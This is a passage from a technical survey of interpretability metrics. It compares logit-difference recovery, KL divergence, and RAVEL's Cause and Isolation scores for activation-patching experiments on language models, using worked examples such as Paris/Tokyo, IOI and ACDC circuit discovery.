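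The second row is an awkward example, though, because Makelov and colleagues argue in the same paper that this patch works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Partial credit reveals weak contributions, but it also gives artificial effects a fairly high score. Someone who looked only at the 4.2% accuracy would have dismissed this direction, correctly, if the goal was to find where the model stores the name's position.

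The two scores put all five patches in the same order, but the gaps between patches differ in size, which matters if a researcher applies a cut-off. Makelov and colleagues write that an FLDD above 100% means the patch makes the model prefer the repeated name more often than not, but the patch in the last row has an FLDD of 111.5% and an accuracy of 45.1%. FLDD is an average, so large shifts on some prompts can lift it above 100% while most answers stay the same. Accuracy also requires the repeated name to have a higher logit than every other token. The DAS directions have an advantage on FLDD as well, since Makelov and colleagues trained them on the logit difference, although they tested them on different names and sentence templates.

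### When the hypothesis predicts a number

The school method for addition doesn't say how far a logit should move, but for IOI Mueller and colleagues use a hypothesis that does. It concerns four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small, which make the model less likely to output the repeated name. The heads carry two signals about this name, its position and its identity. Each signal is 1 if the intervention leaves it alone and −1 if the intervention reverses it, and the hypothesis predicts the correct name's lead over the repeated one:

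$$\text{logit difference} = 0.048 + 2.005 \times \text{position} + 0.768 \times \text{identity}$$

One passage in MIB's appendix describes the subtraction the other way round, but the numbers below only make sense in the order used here. With no intervention, the predicted gap is 2.82. Reversing only the identity should reduce it to 1.29, reversing only the position to −1.19, and reversing both to −2.73.

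The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted gap and the gap in the patched network, so lower is better.

| Method | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| DBM | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DBM on PCA features | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Swapping whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Unlike recovery, squared error measures distance from a target, so it penalizes a patch that overshoots as much as one that falls equally short. It also penalizes features that carry information beyond the variable being tested. Swapping three entire heads (the third and ninth in layer 7 and the sixth in layer 8) gives an error of 2.45 if the researcher treats them as holding the position, but 6.83 if they are treated as holding the identity. The second error is probably higher because the swap also transfers the position.

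These scores are harder to interpret than fractions. An error of 2.20 means a typical miss of about 1.5 logits, but the repeated name should lead by only 1.19 logits after a change of position. The method with the best score in the table can therefore still leave the original answer with the higher logit in some cases.

The two columns also have different scales. Reversing the position should move the gap by 4.01, so a patch that did nothing would have a squared error of about 16 on those pairs. Reversing the identity should move it by only 1.54, so the same patch would have an error of about 2.4. Normal variation between prompts adds to both figures, because the hypothesis predicts the same gap for every prompt with the same signals. An error near 2 is therefore good evidence that the features hold the position, but much weaker evidence that they hold the identity.

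Mueller and colleagues fitted the three coefficients to the network's own responses when they patched all four heads together. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can separate the position and identity signals and reproduce the effect each has within the heads, but it doesn't independently test whether position matters more than identity.

### Other answers and damaged models

A logit difference compares two answers, but sometimes there is no obvious second answer. Zhang and Nanda had this problem when they compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" makes Rome the alternative to Paris. Adding random noise to the words' vectors doesn't provide an alternative, so they had to use the one from the first method.

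Recovery is also hard to measure when the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither prompt would give. For example, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The relevant gap is between the logits for 32 and 42, but the counterfactual run computes a sum whose answer is 77, so its gap between those logits is not a sensible endpoint. A researcher can report the raw change in the gap, or divide it by the base gap as Makelov and colleagues do, but neither number measures what fraction of the expected effect occurred.

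Supporters of the metric see the choice of a second answer as an advantage. Zhang and Nanda imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John, so subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels the head's effect. Mary's probability, or her logit alone, would include that effect. For the continent question, the subtraction likewise removes the contribution of a site that represents only that the answer should be a continent.

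Because of the same cancellation, the metric does not depend on any other token's logit. Recovery at layer B would still be 0.525 if the patch had raised Africa's logit to 30 instead of 3.0, even though the model would then answer Africa almost every time. Probability is more informative here. Asia has a probability of 44% after the patch at layer A but only 37% at layer B, where Africa has about a third of the probability. Layer A therefore scores higher on probability, while layer B scores higher on recovery and IIA.

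Recovery can also rise without any gain for the counterfactual answer. Heimersheim and Nanda are particularly concerned about this because the unpatched model usually gives the wrong answer (here, Europe) a high probability. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that answer's logit and so narrow the gap between the two answers. In the Paris example, a patch that erased everything and made all the logits equal would score 0.5, between the scores of layers A and B. Probability is less vulnerable, since a uniform output over a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would give Asia almost no probability.

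Their remedy is to check each answer individually. The absolute level of a logit means nothing, but in the example we can measure both answers against Africa. At layer A, Asia's lead over Africa grows from 1 to 3 and Europe's shrinks from 5 to 3.2, so the patch strengthened the new answer and weakened the old one. At layer B, Asia's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and Europe goes from 5 ahead of Africa to 0.1 behind it, so by this measure all of the recovery comes from Europe's fall.

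The size of the score also gives some protection against mistaking damage for a real effect. Damage that only flattens the output can make the two answers equally likely, but it can't put the new one clearly ahead. In a case like Paris and Tokyo, where the two gaps are equal in size and opposite in sign, flattening alone can't explain a recovery well above 0.5 or an FLDD well above 100%. Partial scores, which recovery is meant to reveal, need the most checking.

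Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work once the model has run. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. They present this preference as a judgement from experience, and it fits their main use for the metric, exploring a model for components that might matter.

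## Comparing whole output distributions: KL-based faithfulness

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so it includes effects on answers such as Africa that a gap between Europe and Asia leaves out. If $P$ is a reference distribution and $Q$ is the patched model's output distribution, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

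With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, and a lower value means a closer match.

The table shows the KL divergence calculation for the Paris and Tokyo example, with the counterfactual run as the reference. The last two columns give each token's term in the sum.

| Token | Counterfactual run | Layer A | Layer B | Term at A | Term at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.8% | 53.8% | 30.1% | −0.06 | −0.05 |
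| Asia | 97.6% | 44.0% | 36.7% | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Africa | 0.7% | 2.2% | 33.2% | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Total (before rounding the terms) | | | | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Layer A scores better here, although layer B did better on IIA and logit-difference recovery. The patch at layer B moved a third of the probability to Africa, but Africa's own term in the divergence is slightly negative. Layer B scores worse because its patch leaves Asia with less probability than the patch at layer A does. The reference run puts nearly all its probability on Asia, so the divergence is close to $-\ln p(\text{Asia})$, which is 0.82 at layer A and 1.00 at layer B. The score would barely change if the lost probability were spread over a thousand unrelated words instead of going to Africa.

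### Direction, tokens and reference run

KL divergence isn't symmetric. With the patched run's distribution as the first argument, it is 1.51 at layer A and 1.79 at layer B. The patched model's probabilities now weight the terms, so Africa alone contributes 1.30 at layer B. This direction suits a researcher mainly worried that a patch produces answers the reference run would almost never give.

Some researchers compare only a short list of answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. With just Europe and Asia on the list, KL(counterfactual ‖ patched) is 0.70 at layer A and 0.51 at layer B, so layer B is now ahead. *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, which trains a subspace on such lists, splits its cross-entropy loss into parts that make the reversal easy to follow:

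$$-\sum_i \tau_i \ln p_i = H(\tau) + \text{KL}(\tau \,\|\, q) - \ln Z$$

Here $\tau$ is the target distribution over the listed answers, and $H(\tau)$ is its entropy, which no patch can change. The patched model gives the listed answers probabilities $p_i$, which sum to $Z$, and $q$ is these probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, $-\ln Z$ is 0.02 at layer A and 0.40 at layer B, where a third of the probability is on Africa. Adding it to the KL term gives 0.73 for layer A and 0.92 for layer B, so layer A again scores better. The method keeps the $Z$ term for localising variables in arithmetic and drops it for the other tasks. A KL score over the listed answers alone is therefore not evidence that a patch is free of side effects.

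The reference run determines what the KL score measures. Distance from the counterfactual run measures transfer, or how much of that run's behaviour the patch carried over. Distance from the base run measures damage, or preservation if the goal is to leave the output alone. KL(base ‖ patched) is 0.52 at layer A and 1.07 at layer B. Layer A is therefore better if the swap should have no effect, but layer B would look more important to a researcher searching for sites that matter.

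Papers use the phrase "KL from the clean run" for different measurements. Zhang and Nanda copy activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, so their distance from the clean run measures transfer. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) copy corrupted activations into the clean run, so their distance measures damage. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the results can differ. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces it. If the model needs both components, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

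### KL in circuit discovery

Circuit researchers always have a reference distribution, because they can run the full model on the same prompt. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), treats attention heads and feedforward blocks as nodes in a graph and the connections between them as edges. It works backwards from the output, replacing the activation at each edge with the one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if this raises KL(full model ‖ circuit) by less than a chosen threshold.

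Conmy and colleagues give two main reasons for using KL. It doesn't need a hand-picked wrong answer, so it applies to any next-token prediction task. It also can't reward a circuit for scoring higher than the full model. If ACDC maximises the logit difference instead, it accepts every deletion that raises this difference, even when the deleted heads normally suppress the right answer. On IOI, some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. An early attempt to match the model's logit difference rather than maximise it was unstable, with values between 1.5 and 5.0 in a single run.

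They then tested how well each metric recovers circuits that other researchers had found by hand. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. A score of 1 means the method separates the circuit's edges perfectly from the rest, and random ordering would score about 0.5. Each cell gives the score for KL first, then the score for the task's own metric. That metric is a logit difference for IOI and for completing Python docstrings, and a probability difference for Greater-Than (choosing a later year than the one in the prompt).

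| Search method | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 / 0.589 | 0.853 / 0.461 | 0.982 / 0.972 |
| Learned mask (subnetwork probing) | 0.823 / 0.707 | 0.806 / 0.812 | 0.937 / 0.942 |
| Gradient-based importance scores | 0.789 / 0.836 | 0.693 / 0.706 | 0.805 / 0.821 |

ACDC does much better with KL on two tasks, and the learned mask does better with it on one, but the gradient-based method does slightly worse with it on every task. (Conmy and colleagues write that the task metric works better for docstrings with ACDC, but their table has KL marginally ahead.) The benefit may therefore come more from ACDC deleting edges one at a time than from KL itself. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, since they probably contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL only as "the least flawed of all metrics we tried".

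The results are also mixed for the two heads in GPT-2 Small that push the model away from the correct name. ACDC never found them with logit difference. It found them with KL, but only at a very low threshold, which kept 443 edges and several heads that aren't in the published circuit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by exchanging names, KL and logit difference both detected the two heads. But when they used random noise instead, KL and probability also marked an early head as harmful, although earlier work indicates that it helps with the task. They suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal behaviour.

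Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used the KL divergence from the full model as a training loss. Their method gives every edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. During training, it blends some edges' normal activations with replacement values. Gradient descent then adjusts the probabilities to reduce the divergence plus a penalty on the number of edges. On IOI, this produced a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many edges.

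The same work shows how much a circuit's KL depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Li and Janson argue that a replacement removes information and may also insert misleading information, for instance by making the model treat the prompt as a different one. To reduce the misleading information, they train a constant for each component that keeps the ablated model's output as close as possible to the full model's. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the best KL with these constants was 32% lower than with activations from matched counterfactual prompts and 88% lower than with activations from random prompts. Mueller and colleagues adopted the trained constants in MIB but fit them with cross-entropy on the task data, so the reference is the labelled answer instead of the full model's distribution.

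*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses ACDC with KL, but with a stricter rule that limits the circuit's total divergence at the last token. The original rule limits only the increase from each deletion, so small increases can add up. At equal circuit size, ACDC kept 79–99% of the base model's accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while a gradient-based method kept 2–15%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL, because the gradient-based method also ranks edges independently and can return disconnected pieces.

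### Causal hypotheses without a reference distribution

For causal variables, there is often no run whose output distribution is the right reference. In the carry example, the predicted answer is 32, but the base run gives nearly all its probability to 42 and the counterfactual run to 77, so a patch that worked perfectly would produce a distribution far from both. If the counterfactual prompt is "Tokyo is a large city", its output distribution covers ways of continuing that sentence, which are unrelated to continents.

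Even when two prompts share a template, KL divergence from the counterfactual run can penalize a correct patch. Suppose the model gives some probability to "Japan" after the counterfactual prompt "Tokyo is in the continent of". A patch that transfers only the continent shouldn't carry this probability over, but leaving it out would increase the KL divergence.

One solution is to give the predicted token all of the reference probability. The KL divergence then reduces to $-\ln p(\text{32})$, the cross-entropy loss on which DAS normally trains, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. But no hypothesis about the carry implies that the model should be 100% certain, and the loss keeps falling as the patched model becomes more confident than it is in any unpatched run.

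Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured the consequences. In one sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, they used DAS with cross-entropy to learn a single direction just before the output. Patching along that direction moved the log odds between the two answers three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. Comparing the patched output with a reference distribution also penalizes overshooting. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe CDAS, a variant of DAS by Bao and colleagues that trains the patched output to match the counterfactual run's next-token distribution. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the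 Paris example it would be 0.21 at layer A and 0.25 at layer B.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* builds the missing reference distribution from the model's own probabilities. For the carry, the researcher lists two possible sums for each problem, one without the carry and one with it. For 30 + 47 these are 77 and 87, and the model's probability is almost all on 77. The target for 17 + 25 is the same split between 32 and 42, so nearly all of the probability should go to 32. In multiple-choice questions, the researcher transfers the distribution over the four answer positions in the same way, even if the two questions use different letters. When the prompt asks about an attribute that the variable shouldn't affect, the target is the base run's distribution.

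These targets don't require the right answers, so the method can also learn from questions that the model gets wrong. On science questions, its subspace predicted the model's own answers better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did. The researcher must still decide which answers to list and how the variable should change them. The method uses the divergence only as a training loss.

### Objections and remedies

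A divergence from the base run measures the size of a change but not its direction. In the Paris example, a patch that raised Africa's logit from 0 to 4.7 and left Europe's and Asia's unchanged would have a divergence of 0.51 from the base run. That is almost the same as layer A's 0.52, though this patch would not make Asia more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda make the related complaint that KL also tracks a lot of variation researchers may not care about, but they consider it a good metric for comparing the full output.

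The divergence also has no upper limit. If the reference run gives Asia a probability of 98% and the patched run gives it one in a million, that token adds 13.5 nats. If nine other pairs each have a divergence of 0.2, this one pair raises the average from 0.2 to about 1.5, so a median or a plot of individual pairs is a useful check.

Raw KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. Conmy and colleagues report that the hand-made IOI circuit has a divergence of 0.44 and keeps 79% of the model's logit difference, while the Greater-Than circuit has a divergence of 0.078 and keeps 86% of the model's probability difference. The comparison is rough because the two percentages use different metrics, but they are much closer to each other than the KL values, which differ nearly sixfold.

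Measuring a patch's effect relative to the unpatched divergence makes the score's sign and scale easier to interpret. Zhang and Nanda define the effect as the reduction in divergence from the run that supplied the activations, so it is negative if the patch moves the output further from that run. In the Paris example, the divergence before patching is 3.83. Patching layer A lowers it by 3.12 (82%), and patching layer B lowers it by 2.95 (77%). Like logit-difference recovery, this fraction becomes unstable when the two unpatched runs have nearly identical outputs.

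These percentages look much better than the recoveries of 0.475 and 0.525 for the same patches, because KL falls steeply at first and then levels off. A patch that gave Europe and Asia equal logits of 3 and left Africa at 0 would remove 84% of the divergence while closing only half of the logit gap. Over the three listed answers, even a patch that made all the logits equal would remove 75%. Over a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that patch would leave a divergence of about 10.7 nats, far more than with no patch.

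## Changing one attribute and sparing the others: cause and isolation scores

A patch that makes the model put Paris in Asia may have changed only the continent, or it may have replaced everything the model has worked out about the city. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by asking only about the continent, so they also ask the patched model about something that should stay the same, such as the language people speak in Paris. The Cause score is the share of interventions that change the target attribute to its counterfactual value, and the Isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes at their base values. Huang and colleagues defined both scores for RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models).

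### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL has five types of entity and 23 attributes, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
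| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent. Its time zone is good evidence of its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, though both have numbers as answers.

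There are two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt stops where the attribute's value should come next, and it can be a sentence such as "Paris is in the continent of" or an unfinished entry in a data file. Entity prompts, which come from Wikipedia, only mention the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The base input must be an attribute prompt because the test checks the model's answer.

The dataset also has two train-test splits, one that holds out entities but keeps the same prompt templates and one that does the reverse. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama2-7B's activations and tested them on both splits. With new templates, the classifiers were almost always right. With new entities, they got the continent right 96% of the time, the country 78%, the latitude 18% and the past tense of a verb 0%. They always failed on past tense because every verb in the dataset has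 its own past tense, and a classifier can't predict a label it never saw in training. Features that do well on new templates but not on new entities may work only for the entities in the training set.

### The two scores and their average

Suppose the features $F$ supposedly hold attribute $A$. Let $b_A$ be a base prompt that asks for $A$ of the entity $E$, and let $c$ be a counterfactual prompt that mentions another entity, $E'$. If $\Pr$ stands for the share of test pairs, then

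$$\text{Cause} = \Pr\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{F \leftarrow c}(b_A) = A_{E'}\,\big]$$

$$\text{Isolation} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{F \leftarrow c}(b_B) = B_E\,\big]$$

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attributes for that type of entity, and $B$ is each attribute other than $A$ in turn. The score for cities is the average Disentangle score of the six city attributes, and the overall score is the average of the scores for the five entity types.

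The case for pairing the scores is that either one is easy to maximise alone. Swapping the whole vector can give a perfect Cause score, and an intervention that does nothing has a perfect Isolation score, provided the unpatched model answers correctly. (Huang and colleagues kept only entities and prompts that Llama2-7B handles well, with an accuracy of 94–97%.)

In the running example, the patch at layer A changes neither answer, so Cause is 0 and Isolation is 1. The patch at layer B changes both, so Cause is 1 and Isolation is 0. Both layers have a Disentangle score of 0.5, and so does an intervention that does nothing.

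These extremes also occur in practice. The next table shows three results, as percentages, from Huang and colleagues' experiments on held-out entities. The Cause and Isolation scores are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from them. The minimum, product and harmonic mean are not part of RAVEL.

| Features | Cause | Isolation | Average | Minimum | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
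| None swapped (ideal case) | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DBM, size of an object | 2.0 | 98.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| PCA, past tense of a verb | 95.3 | 4.6 | 50.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| DBM, longitude of a city | 57.0 | 44.9 | 51.0 | 44.9 | 25.6 | 50.2 |

The DBM features for size change almost nothing, and the PCA features for past tense change almost everything. The average puts both level with the features for longitude, which have middling scores on each test. The minimum, product and harmonic mean all separate the two lopsided results from the balanced one, but none of them shows which of the two scores is low. For example, layers A and B would both score 0 on all three.

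The balanced result may not deserve its higher score. The DBM features for longitude changed the longitude 57% of the time and disturbed the other attributes 55% of the time, so they are barely specific to longitude. We could score about as well by tossing a coin and swapping all of the city's attributes if it lands heads. That procedure would score 50% on Cause, Isolation and their harmonic mean, even though it doesn't separate longitude from the other attributes.

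This is the best argument for the plain average, which we can rewrite as

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause} - (1 - \text{Isolation})\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the rate at which the patch makes the intended change minus the rate at which it disturbs another attribute. It is zero if the patch always swaps everything, never swaps anything, or swaps according to a coin toss, so a patch with no specificity scores 0.5. A Disentangle score of 60% therefore means the two rates differ by only 20 percentage points, and readers who compare the score with zero instead of 0.5 will think it better than it is.

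Scores can also fall below 50%, because an answer that fits neither entity lowers the Cause score on one prompt and the Isolation score on another. Full-vector patching scored 40.5% on held-out entities, which is worse than making no intervention.

### Other ways to combine them

Researchers in a related area do use the harmonic mean. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, studied methods that edit an activation directly instead of replacing it with one from another input. They call RAVEL's framework "broadly analogous" to theirs. In their test sentences, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT has to supply the verb. The edit should change whether the model treats the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, without changing the grammatical number it assigns to "keys".

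Canby and colleagues judge this by training separate classifiers, called validation probes, to read both properties from the edited activation, instead of checking BERT's answers. Completeness measures how close the reading for "boy" comes to the intended value, and selectivity measures how little the reading for "keys" changes. Both use the probes' probabilities, so selectivity can drop because of a side effect that RAVEL's Isolation score would miss because it is too small to change any answer.

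They combine completeness and selectivity with a harmonic mean, which they call reliability, because an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but should still score zero. In BERT's last layer, a method that tries to erase the property (INLP) had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. Its reliability is 0.46, while a plain average would give it 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 for doing nothing. A method that uses the same classifiers to push the property to its opposite value (AlterRep) had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. A plain average would rank the six methods they tested in the same order, so the harmonic mean changes only the gaps between scores here. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same harmonic mean to Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

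Researchers face the same problem with precision and recall in ordinary classification. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (2026) compares rankings by arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means with the rankings by each original score, and calls an arbitrarily chosen mean "a recipe for trouble". The paper does not cover interchange interventions, but it is a reason not to adopt the harmonic mean automatically.

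Papers that use RAVEL have mostly kept the plain average. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), argues that merging its metrics into one score would need arbitrary weights that could hide trade-offs, yet its RAVEL score is the average of Cause and Isolation. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) compares SAEs trained with and without an extra constraint and finds their averages about equal, which could still hide a gain in Cause and a matching loss in Isolation. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports the two scores separately as well as averaged. The separate scores show its main result, a Cause score of 0.6, which is roughly double that of other SAEs with similar sparsity. This gain counts for only half as much in the average.

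### How many features to swap

Swapping more features usually raises the Cause score and lowers the Isolation score. Huang and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the number of swapped features from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. We should expect this trend, since swapping no dimensions changes nothing and swapping all of them is full-vector patching.

Canby and colleagues found the same tension when they varied the strength of an edit. Beyond a certain strength, selectivity dropped and reliability levelled off or declined.

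The choice of feature size therefore depends on how the two scores are weighted. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions for DAS and kept the number with the best Disentangle score on validation data. For most attributes, the larger sizes scored best. The Disentangle score thus helps to select the features that it is later used to evaluate. If a method can't separate an attribute from the others at all, every feature size will score near 50% and small fluctuations may determine which one is chosen. That could explain lopsided results such as DBM's for the size attribute and PCA's for past tense.

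DAS has no reason to protect Isolation, because its training loss rewards only the change to the target attribute. MDAS adds a penalty for side effects:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDAS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(B)$$

The first term is the ordinary DAS loss. Each term in the sum falls as the base value of another attribute, $B$, becomes more probable after the same swap. The target attribute and the average of the others have equal weight, as in the Disentangle score.

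For a city's country, the DAS features changed the attribute in 83.8% of cases on held-out entities (Cause) but left the other attributes alone in only 30.1% (Isolation). With MDAS, Cause fell to 65.6% and Isolation rose to 82.7%. The Disentangle score rose from 57% to 74%, so MDAS did better by that measure. A researcher who mainly wanted to know whether the site holds the country at all might still prefer the DAS features.

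### Balanced IIA is almost the same score

MIB's city task has no separate Cause and Isolation scores, but its IIA contains both. Half of the base prompts that Mueller and colleagues use ask about the attribute under test, and accuracy on this half is what Cause measures. On the other half the answer should stay the same, which is what Isolation measures. Hence

$$\text{IIA} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Cause} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Isolation}$$

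MIB matches RAVEL only approximately, because it covers only country, continent and language, and because it pools the prompts about the two attributes that should stay the same, whereas RAVEL scores each attribute separately and then averages. On both benchmarks, leaving the model unchanged scores 50%. Full-vector patching, averaged over layers, scores close to that on MIB's city task, between 45% and 53%.

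So the choice between IIA and the paired scores matters less on this task than their names suggest. It matters more whether researchers publish the cause and isolation scores separately. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* follows MIB's procedure and also reports a single figure for each attribute.

In MIB, country has the lowest average IIA of the three attributes for every method except full-vector patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that country may be harder to disentangle than the others, but a low IIA could also mean that the swaps often fail to change the country. RAVEL's separate Cause and Isolation scores distinguish these explanations for Llama2-7B. Among the six city attributes, DAS's features for country have the second-highest Cause score and the lowest Isolation score, so the difficulty is in changing the country without changing other attributes.

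### Attributes that belong together

The main objection to Isolation is that some attributes may not be separate in the model, or even in the world. Suppose a researcher swaps Paris's country from France to Japan and then asks the model for the continent. Under Isolation, only Europe is correct, although no Japanese city is in Europe. If the model works out the continent from the country, a perfect swap of the country should change the continent to Asia, which would lower the Isolation score.

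MIB's hypothesis assumes that the model uses a city's name to look up its country, continent and language as three separate facts, with no step from country to continent. A low score could therefore mean that the featurizer failed or that this assumption is wrong.

We would expect country to be the hardest attribute to change without affecting the others, since it determines the continent and largely determines the language and time zone, while the continent determines none of the others. DAS's Isolation scores on held-out entities fit this, at 30% for country and 67% for continent.

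Logical ties don't explain every case in which attributes are hard to separate. Huang and colleagues found two pairs especially difficult, country with language and latitude with longitude. Latitude and longitude are among the least correlated attributes in the dataset, so the difficulty there probably comes from how the model stores coordinates. Changing DAS's features for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Spelling may explain some of that, because many time zones have names that begin with the continent, such as "Asia/Shanghai".

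Huang and colleagues accept that no feature may exist with perfect Cause and Isolation scores, but argue that when two attributes are hard to separate, this is "an insight into how knowledge is structured in the model". They note that the same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried, even though the methods have different training objectives. This is decent evidence that the difficulty comes from the model, but all five methods look for linear features, and a non-linear featurizer might still separate the pairs.

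The reply works best for comparisons between methods. If two methods are tested on the same model and the same attributes, their scores have the same unknown ceiling, and the method with the higher score has separated the attributes more. The reply doesn't help interpret the size of a single score, because a Disentangle score of 70% might be nearly the best possible for country but poor for continent.

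When attributes are tied, the average can also reward a method that rarely changes the target attribute. On held-out prompt templates, adding the isolation loss to DAS raised the Isolation score for a city's language from 27.7% to 90.3%, but Cause fell from 54% to 20%. The Disentangle score, which averages the two, rose from 41% to 55%, while their harmonic mean fell from 37% to 33%.

Verbs are a more extreme case. On held-out verbs, the isolation loss cut the Cause score for past tense from 92% to 1.2%. A verb's past tense and third-person form both come from the verb, so there may be no feature that changes "sealed" to "expanded" without also changing "seals".

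Huang and colleagues also make their comparison conditional on the methods being faithful to the model. *HyperDAS* (2025) reports a high score without such faithfulness. HyperDAS trains a second network to choose which tokens to patch, and during training it can blend vectors from several positions. It reached a Disentangle score of about 94% on occupations at each of three strengths of a penalty meant to make the choice of tokens sparse. Under the strongest penalty, however, the token selection broke down and the patch blended all the hidden states. That version failed completely when each base token had to take its replacement from a single counterfactual token.

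### The attributes nobody tests

The isolation score covers only the attributes a benchmark includes. RAVEL doesn't test a city's population or mayor, so a patch that also made the model give Tokyo's population for Paris would not lower the score. *SAEBench* notes more generally that such tests need reliable labels, which exist for only a small part of what a language model represents.

The Isolation score also depends on which attributes are tested. Suppose that swapping the country always changes the language too, but no other attribute. With MIB's three attributes, one of the two others stays the same, so Isolation is 50%. With RAVEL's six, four of the five others stay the same, so Isolation is 80%, even though the features and the side effect are identical. A researcher could raise the score further by adding attributes that have little to do with the country. It therefore helps to publish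 the result for each attribute, as Huang and colleagues do in a grid that shows how often each swap changes every city attribute.

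## How the metric changes which layer looks best

Researchers often summarize a sweep over layers by naming the highest-scoring layer. In Huang and colleagues' results for a city's country, which layer scores highest depends on whether the score includes Isolation.

### A city's country in Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues trained a separate MDAS feature for the country at each of the model's 32 layers, always at the last token of the city's name, and tested it on held-out cities. The Cause score is low in the earliest layers and fairly high from layer 8 onwards. Isolation is only about 0.5 at layer 8 and rises to about 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaks. Even if Cause stayed constant between the two layers, the gain in Isolation would add about 0.15 to the Disentangle score.

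A researcher who only wants to know where a swap can change the country could therefore stop at layer 8, but one who wants to change it without also changing the language or the continent would choose layer 16.

The Cause score is probably low in the first layers because Llama2 splits "Paris" into two tokens, and the vector at the second, "is", can't identify the city until attention brings in information from the first. By layer 8, the vector may identify the city but not yet hold its country separately from its other attributes. A swap large enough to change the country would then also change which city the later layers look up, and so change the other answers.

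Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually disentangles the attributes across layers. MDAS penalises side effects, so careless training alone doesn't explain the low Isolation score at layer 8. But a non-linear featurizer might find a separate feature for the country at that layer. The curve also covers only one attribute at one token position in one model, which is too little evidence to assume that layers 8 and 16 are important for other attributes.

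### The last layer can succeed by construction

In MIB's multiple-choice task, swapping the whole vector at the prompt's last token in Gemma 2's last layer gives a perfect score for the answer letter. Mueller and colleagues call this success "logically guaranteed". Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after this site, so the patched model must give the same output as on the counterfactual question. The perfect score therefore doesn't show where the model worked out the answer.

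Logit-difference recovery and KL divergence also give the last layer the best possible score. The patched run has exactly the same logits as the counterfactual run, so its recovery is 1 and its KL divergence from that run is 0.

Choosing suitable inputs can avoid this problem. The table shows the result of swapping the full vector at the last token of the last layer, assuming the model answers both unpatched prompts correctly.

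| Variable | Base input | Counterfactual input | Output after the swap | Output the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Salmon question, answer D | Same question with new order and letters, answer F | F | F |
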